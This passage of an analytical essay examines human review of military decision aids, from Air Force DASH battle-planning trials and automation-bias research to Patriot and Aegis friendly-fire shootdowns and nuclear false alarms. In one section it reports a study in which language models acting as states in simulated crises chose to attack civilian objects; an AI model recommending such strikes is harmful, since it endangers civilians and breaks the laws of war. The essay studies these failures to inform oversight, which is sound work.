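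| DASH 3 | Build a full plan | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under 1 minute | 97% workable for the best tool |

The DASH 1 figures come from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), written by an Air Force press officer. Crews always worked through a scenario unaided first, then a similar one with the software, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

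Officials have described the speed of DASH 2 in several ways. The U.S. Department of War's official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports under ten seconds per recommendation and 30 times as many options as people produced. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described a sixteen-fold gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times in the table, from which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold increase in plans per second. The wait for a set of plans, which matters more to a commander, fell by a factor of about 120.

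Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. A reviewer needs to know both the weapon and the weather to notice this error. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to improve, but wanted a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to confirm that plans were workable.

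His account is compatible with the official one, because people's plans fail too, but the software produces far more plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 1,800 of each tool's solutions were not. Nobody would read them all, and the software ranked them, so the most important figure is the share of bad plans near the top of the list, which the releases do not give.

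With Claude's figures, a crew would also have time to check the machine's ten plans. If it took the 16 minutes that people needed to write three, it could spend about a minute and a half on each of the ten. The crew would have more plans to choose from, and perhaps better ones, but it would not save any time.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool in DASH 3 did far better than the battle managers. But the comparison is between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance, and the release gives no success rates for the other six. The simulation also did not fully include weather, and staff added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the tools had learned to avoid mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon.

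The releases also omit who decided whether a plan was workable and what criteria they used, so an outsider cannot tell whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Air Force researchers at the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, and officers from the programme that ran the exercises announced the results.

The published results do not show how many bad plans the battle managers caught. The call for proposals for DASH 3, on the procurement site BidNet Direct, listed the accuracy of the human-machine team's decisions among its core questions, but the 97% figure measures only the machine's part in those decisions. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "80% solutions" and said they increased her trust in the system. Her trust may be justified, but growing trust can also lead to automation bias.

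A larger exercise in May 2026 combined three tools in sequence. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. If so, the crew spent the saved time on more tasks, at about ten minutes each, rather than on checking the first one for longer. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's release on a later 2026 exercise, contains no figures for speed or workable plans.

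Ohlund has also described how he expects the human role to change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he used "in the loop" for a person who helps build the decision, and "on the loop" for one who makes the final choice after a computer has recommended, sorted and ranked the options. By the usual definitions, both are in the loop because nothing happens without a person's approval. But his distinction is useful because a person who helped build the plan can compare the machine's version with their own work.

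### Unlawful plans

A reviewer may have to catch unlawful plans as well as unworkable ones. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

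These were general-purpose models that had not been adapted for military use, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates do not describe a current targeting system. But the rates differed between models, so a headquarters that changes its software may leave the same number of reviewers with more or fewer unlawful proposals to find. Drinkall tested the models without a human reviewer, so the experiment did not measure how many of these strikes a legal adviser would have stopped.

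### Pauses, warnings, planted errors and second readers

Several remedies have worked in experiments, though usually with drawbacks. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal with help from a fallible AI. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to decide first, and some saw advice only if they asked for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received a recommendation with an explanation. But the better a design worked, the less participants liked it, so busy users would probably switch such designs off.

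Displaying the machine's uncertainty has had weaker effects. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people relied more on a model when it displayed high confidence, as they should. But their decisions did not become more accurate overall, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. A confidence score can help a reviewer choose which cases to check, but the reviewer still needs some way of finding the right answer. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found no significant benefit, on average, from showing explanations or confidence.

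People also stop looking for things they seldom find, a weakness that planted errors address. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for objects in a task resembling baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. This suggests that improving a machine can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found the same pattern among people using decision aids, who made more automation-bias errors when the aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

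Exposing people to deliberate failures can counteract this. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience rare faults in an aid while training for a simulated control room. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though some people still followed it when it was wrong. Airports go further and insert images of fake weapons into real screening. A military that inserted fake targets would need a reliable way to remove each one before anyone fired at it.

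Adding a second person who sees the same screen may do little to catch the machine's errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss problems it failed to report. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. A second person would probably be more useful if they had separate information, or had to reach a judgement before seeing the first person's.

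### When a check is worth the time

Whether review improves the results depends on both kinds of human error. Let *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the check helps only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

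Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the review helps as long as the reviewer rejects fewer than about 5.6% of the correct recommendations. If the machine is wrong 3% of the time, like the best DASH 3 tool, that limit falls to about 1.5%. But if a wrongful attack does nine times as much harm as a missed valid one, the limit at the same 3% error rate rises to about 14%. A reviewer who rejects too many correct recommendations to be useful in choosing aircraft routes can therefore still reduce harm in choosing whom to attack.

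A reviewer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad rejects both at the same rate, so *c* equals *r*. If both kinds of error do equal harm, this review helps only when the machine is wrong more than half the time. The adults who did little better than chance on the aircraft task were close to this position. Review is most useful when the reviewer is skilled, has information that the machine lacks, and forms a view before seeing the recommendation.

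These experiments leave out much of what makes military review difficult. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, but an analyst may work through hundreds of recommendations in a shift, most of them correct, under a superior who wants more. Nobody in the experiments was tired from weeks of war or had lost friends to the enemy. Kahn and her colleagues could not measure how often people failed to notice something the machine had missed, and they want similar tests of sergeants and experienced officers. A test of individuals also cannot reproduce an organisation's habits, such as the reliance on automatic settings that Horowitz and Kahn cite as a factor in the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003. An air force could test several of these conditions in its own exercises by planting known errors among the machine's plans, varying the time allowed, and publishing how many of the errors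 the crews found.

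## Missile defence: seconds to decide

Researchers can choose the time limit in an experiment, but in missile defence it depends on the incoming missile, and no commander on the defending side can extend it by changing an order or a quota. This makes missile defence the strongest case for letting a machine fire by itself. Armed forces have allowed this for decades, and on several occasions they have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, sometimes with a person making the final decision.

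### A time budget

The curve of the earth hides a missile that skims the waves until it is close, so a ship's radar might first detect it 25 km away. The missile would then reach the ship in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The crew cannot use all of that time. The radar has to establish the missile's course, and someone or something has to identify it. The interceptor, the missile that the defender launches, then needs time to reach a meeting point at a safe distance from the ship. What remains for a person is

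seconds left = (*D* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *d* ÷ *u* − *t*

where *D* is the distance at which the radar first sees the missile, *d* the closest acceptable distance for the interception, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed, and *t* the time for tracking and identification. The table uses invented values of 5 km for *d*, 800 metres a second for *u* and 10 seconds for *t*.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
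|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 25 km | 83 s | 28 s |
| Less the last 5 km, where interception comes too late | 17 s | 6 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 6 s | 6 s |
| Less tracking and identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 50 s | 6 s |

In 50 seconds an officer can study the screen, ask another ship's crew what they see and perhaps get an answer. Six seconds is enough to press a button, but people in the driving experiments needed longer to take in the traffic around them.

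A careful defender also wants time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If it takes five seconds to see whether the first shot worked, the time a person has to decide falls from 50 seconds to 35 for the slower missile. The faster missile leaves no time for a second shot, even if the machine fires as soon as it can.

Operators have even less time for each decision when many missiles arrive together. With 20 of the slower missiles and ten seconds per approval, one operator can approve only five launches in 50 seconds. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, accepts in *Patriot Wars* that such a saturation attack requires a high level of automation, although he is otherwise a critic of automatic fire. He adds that operators who supervise the machine too closely can also be overwhelmed.

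An airborne radar that sees the faster missile at 50 km gives a person about 34 seconds to decide instead of 6. So even an inherent time limit depends partly on what equipment the defender has bought and where it is.

Vehicle protection systems leave a person no time to decide when a grenade will reach the tank in half a second. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* notes that two such systems, Trophy and Iron Fist, work in milliseconds. The group proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack, but exempts defences like these.

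### What people still decide

The crew of an automatic defence system makes most of its decisions before any missile appears, including which operating mode to use. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, can search, track and fire without further orders once a sailor has set it to automatic. Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, has modes in which the crew approves each launch. In another mode, Auto-Special, it fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone intervenes.

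Commanders also choose the zone to defend and the types of target, for instance only objects above a certain speed that are heading for the ship. Someone can veto a shot if there is time.

How much control an operator has over Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, depends on its mode. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can abort the interceptor in flight in either mode. But Hawley found that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence what the system did.

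An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complex for a person to direct. Hawley says the Army was overconfident in the system after the war.

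### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

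The battery sent the Tornado a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a procedure known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry thought that a power failure had probably disabled its IFF equipment without warning the airmen. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

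The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but the inquiry had access to witness statements and the wreckage. *Lessons Learned*, on the Australian Army's education website The Cove, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction.

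Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed, according to the Ministry of Defence. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A real anti-radiation missile would have justified firing quickly. In this case, the crew thought they had little time because the computer had misclassified the Tornado as such a missile, and they needed more time to check that classification.

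Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Hawley says the Army had chosen to use Patriot in automatic mode, but according to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. If so, their approval added little, because almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. According to Hawley, batteries therefore stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

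On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the military's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the same track and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the people at the other sites more confident that the track was a missile. But the batteries used the same kind of system, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Two-person crews in the flight experiments had the same weakness when both people looked at the same automated display.

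According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Hawley attributes the original track to radar interference and says that no ballistic missile existed. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. According to the military's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

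If Hawley is right, the second look failed because making a launcher ready, which was supposed to come before the decision to fire, amounted to that decision in automatic mode. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that it would not discipline anyone.

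### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken engagements give an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights. Since there were only nine real missiles, two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report called that rate unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. These figures are only a rough guide to the system's accuracy, because some flights never came near a battery and others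 passed several.

The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but not to a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data sharing and repairs to an IFF system that had also performed badly in exercises. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that an Army briefing had already recommended operating the batteries manually.

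A crew may still be right to fire when it is far from certain that the target is a missile. Lecture slides on the shootdowns from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare thousands of possible deaths from failing to launch with fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft. By the formula used earlier for the white van, if a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing does less expected harm once the chance of a real missile exceeds 0.2%. But an anti-radiation missile threatens mainly the battery. If it would kill ten people, the threshold rises to about 17%. A habit of firing early that makes sense when defending a city from chemical weapons is therefore much harder to justify for a battery defending itself.

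Requiring human approval had a drawback too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, required them to get its permission for every shot. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Training and trust

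In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley blames the Army more than the software. After 1991 the Army cut training and gave the crews' jobs to less experienced people. Training concentrated on rote drills and certifying crews for duty, so operators could follow a procedure but had little practice with ambiguous cases. Hawley argues that a weapon with such a crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

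Hawley wants training to use difficult cases to teach crews when they can trust the machine and when they should question it. The Army added situations like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to query a classification. But in 2017 he still thought the training was too short, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He also doubted that any training could make people reliable at watching a system for hours and then intervening within seconds. So the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control is sound only if operators also get the skill and information to use it.

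### Vincennes and Gettysburg

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine's data are broadly correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off from an airport that military jets also used. The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code. Operators told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The captain mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

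Navy investigators found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That was several times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had, though the captain was also directing a gun battle. An officer who read the altitude correctly could have saved the airliner, but the displays showed altitude only as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings under stress to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as evidence that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to such accidents.

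Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite mistake and trusted data that were wrong. The ship was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and mistook two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The first destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

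Several sources of information had failed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty and the operators on duty didn't know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had broken down repeatedly, a landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

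The captain decided to fire, so there was a human in the loop. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. By then it was too late to recall either missile.

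The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain of command the following month. It has also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that The War Zone says affected other ships.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, missiles, drones and many friendly aircraft shared the same airspace. By early December the United States had lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). None of these losses was clearly caused by an automatic air defence system.

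Three of the aircraft were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missiles fired from the ground, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the case suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that one pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The fourth was an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Pitas and Lang's *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports the military's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

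If these accounts are right, keeping a pilot in charge of the weapon did not prevent the errors. The accounts do not show that automatic defences are safer, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft those defences tracked or how often crews used automatic mode.

### When aircraft share the sky

Few people object to automatic defence against munitions, partly because the target has no one on board. Firing too late can mean losing a ship, while an unnecessary shot usually just wastes an interceptor, though falling debris can hurt people. Once crewed aircraft enter the same airspace, automatic fire can kill the people it is meant to protect, and friendly flights may vastly outnumber attacks.

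A commander can use different modes for different targets, if the system allows it. A ballistic missile falls along a steep, fast path that no airliner follows, which makes automatic fire easier to justify, although the false track of 2003 shows that radar can report a missile that isn't there. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second is easier to confuse with a light aircraft, but it takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km. With the values used earlier, that leaves a person over six minutes to check.

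The hardest targets to identify are cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which can resemble a jet on radar and may leave a crew a minute or less to decide. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Super Hornet both believed they faced one of these missiles. A working IFF system, a second source of data and agreed return routes can help more than a faster computer here, because they let a crew rule out a friendly aircraft in the time available.

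## Nuclear warning: minutes to decide, and no way to undo a mistake

A government has minutes to respond to a reported nuclear attack, longer than the seconds a ship's crew may have, but a mistake would do far more harm. A government that launches ballistic missiles in response to a false alarm starts a nuclear war and cannot recall them. Several nuclear-armed states have therefore promised that a person will decide whether to launch, however little time there is.

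### From the satellite to the leader

A missile launched from Russia takes somewhat less than 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Governments keep their exact procedures secret, so the values in this table are rough.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
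| Warning officers assess the report | 3 | 3 |
| Staff reach the leader and explain the options | 4 | 4 |
| Staff send the order and crews launch | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 17 | 2 |

In the American system, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, check that the sensors are working and state how confident they are that the attack is real. If they cannot dismiss the report, senior commanders join a conference call and eventually bring in the president. Ground radars are a separate check, but they cannot detect a land-based missile until it rises above their horizon, perhaps ten minutes after launch.

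Many published estimates give the president ten minutes or less to decide, because planners want their own missiles launched and well away before the first enemy warheads land. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

The defender's own plans determine whether its leader has to decide before an enemy missile lands. Leaders have to hurry mainly because they want to fire land-based missiles before the attack destroys them in their silos. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and each prime minister writes sealed instructions for their commanders in case an attack destroys the government. A leader who relies on submarines can wait to find out whether the warning is real before deciding to retaliate.

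### Why governments want a person to decide

Launching early does not stop the incoming missiles. The formula used earlier for the white van applies here too. Let *F* be the harm of launching because of a false alarm, and *M* the harm of failing to launch in time during a real attack. *M* covers only the missiles lost in their silos and any weakening of deterrence, because the cities that the attack destroys are lost either way. If *F* is 1,000 times *M*, a leader should launch only when at least 99.9% sure that the attack is real.

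No sensor alone can give that assurance, and developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test a machine on. The decision also depends on things that sensors do not measure, such as whether a single missile was launched by accident and what the other government wants.

The law supports the same conclusion. As Amoroso and colleagues recall, the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. The court left open only an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake, and somebody has to judge whether a situation meets that test. Lawyers have barely explored what follows if a state retaliates in the honest but mistaken belief that it is under attack.

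### Three false alarms

Warning officers judge many more alarms than ever reach a leader. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that American officers had evaluated 147 false alarms in 18 months, about two a week, to determine whether they were attacks. The officers dismissed nearly all of them quickly.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and three other command centres showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none of them had detected a launch, and called off the alert after about six minutes. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computer. NORAD later built a separate centre for such tests.

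On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern and differed between command centres, and the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and a faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

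Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that one such report nearly reached the president. An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 220 missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no attack. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

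On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The system gave its report the highest reliability rating. US-Soviet relations were tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Petrov could not launch anything, but his report would have gone to the officers who advised the Soviet leadership.

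Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had been only about 50% sure. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and imperfect. Ground radars could not have detected a missile until minutes later, and their failure to pick one up then confirmed his judgement. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

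In the two American cases, officers could bypass the faulty computers and check the original sensor data. Petrov had to decide before his independent check was available, and his reasoning would have misled him if the Americans had begun with a small strike. His success shows the value of an officer who understands the machine, but a warning system should not depend on having such an officer on duty.

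### The chance that an alarm is real

Petrov's doubts were statistically sound. Suppose that a false alarm serious enough to reach a leader occurs once in 10 years and a real attack once in 1,000 years, and that the system detects every real attack. In 1,000 years there would be 100 false alarms and one real one:

chance that an alarm is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) = 1 in 101

The system in this example never misses an attack, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false.

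If a second, independent sensor confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of the first sensor's false alarms, it would confirm, on average, one of the 100 false alarms and 0.99 of the one real attack. A confirmed alarm would therefore be real about half the time. The table extends the calculation.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 1 in 101 |
| Independent second sensor confirms | About 1 in 2 |
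| Independent second and third sensors confirm | About 99 in 100 |
| Independent second sensor sees nothing | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Second sensor confirms, but repeats half of the first one's false alarms | About 1 in 52 |

Even three agreeing sensors fall short of the 99.9% in the earlier example. The last row shows that a second sensor adds little if it shares the first one's faults. In 1979 several command centres saw the same false attack, but their agreement was weak evidence because their screens drew on the same computer.

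The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the warning, which nobody can measure. If a crisis makes a real attack as likely as a false alarm, a report from one sensor is right half the time. The same report is therefore more convincing during a crisis, so a leader is more likely to act on a false one.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared that an attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. He told the American researcher Bruce Blair about it, and Blair described it publicly in 1993.

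By Yarynich's account, Perimeter stayed dormant until the leadership activated it in a crisis. It then checked sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground shocks, and tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

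On this account, Perimeter kept a human in the loop. Yarynich said that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership had rejected it. Other former officials have described the system as more automatic, and outsiders can't inspect it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How automated it is now is not publicly known.

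The officers in the bunker would have had little basis for refusing, because they would have been cut off from their superiors, with only the system's own sensor data as evidence of what had happened. Their approval might have been no more of a safeguard than that of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado.

Even so, Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Yarynich defended it on these grounds. Britain's sealed instructions serve the same purpose without automation. Perimeter's benefit depends on it staying inactive when there has been no attack, and its designers could not test it in the conditions they built it for.

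### Does AI buy leaders time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would detect launches sooner and make fewer errors, giving leaders more of the 30 minutes to think. Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion for three reasons. High accuracy in tests cannot show whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes. Researchers have also found that small changes to an image can make AI systems commit errors that no person would make, and an enemy might exploit this. Finally, officers may be unable to understand why the system raised an alarm. They must therefore check its output, which may take at least as much time as the system saved.

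This reply is right about some uses of AI but not all, because officers already check alarms without AI. What matters is how much extra checking the machine requires:

time gained = time the machine saves − extra time needed to check it

Suppose AI cuts the assessment in the first table from three minutes to 30 seconds. If it only points out a heat source in a satellite image, officers can look at the image and ask the radar stations, as they would have done anyway, and they save the full two and a half minutes. But if it merges all the data into a single score, and officers need four more minutes to find out what the score is based on, the assessment takes a minute and a half longer than it did without AI.

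Faster assessment by software at the satellite centre also cannot speed up radar confirmation, because the radar cannot detect missiles that are still below its horizon. A leader who waits for that confirmation will still get it at the tenth minute.

AI is most likely to save time on tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as connecting a conference call or matching a heat source to an announced space launch. Software might have spotted within seconds that the missile counts on warning screens in June 1980 made no sense. AI could also look for signs that a country is preparing to launch missiles, which might give hours of warning. But missile crews make similar preparations for exercises, and a leader who launched missiles because of such a forecast would be striking first.

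Better accuracy would help less than it seems. If AI eliminated nine out of ten false alarms in the earlier example, there would still be 10 false alarms and one real attack in 1,000 years, so 10 of the 11 alarms would be false.

Governments might also use the time gained for something other than deliberation. Speakers at a forum on banning nuclear weapons warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). This could happen if a government feared that an enemy's faster targeting threatened its missiles and planned to launch them sooner. In October, Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said that the margin for human judgement was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain", and that as AI spreads into early warning and intelligence, it becomes hard to say when people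 lose control (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A leader might also ask an AI system what to do about a warning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models reason in such a situation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in games. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

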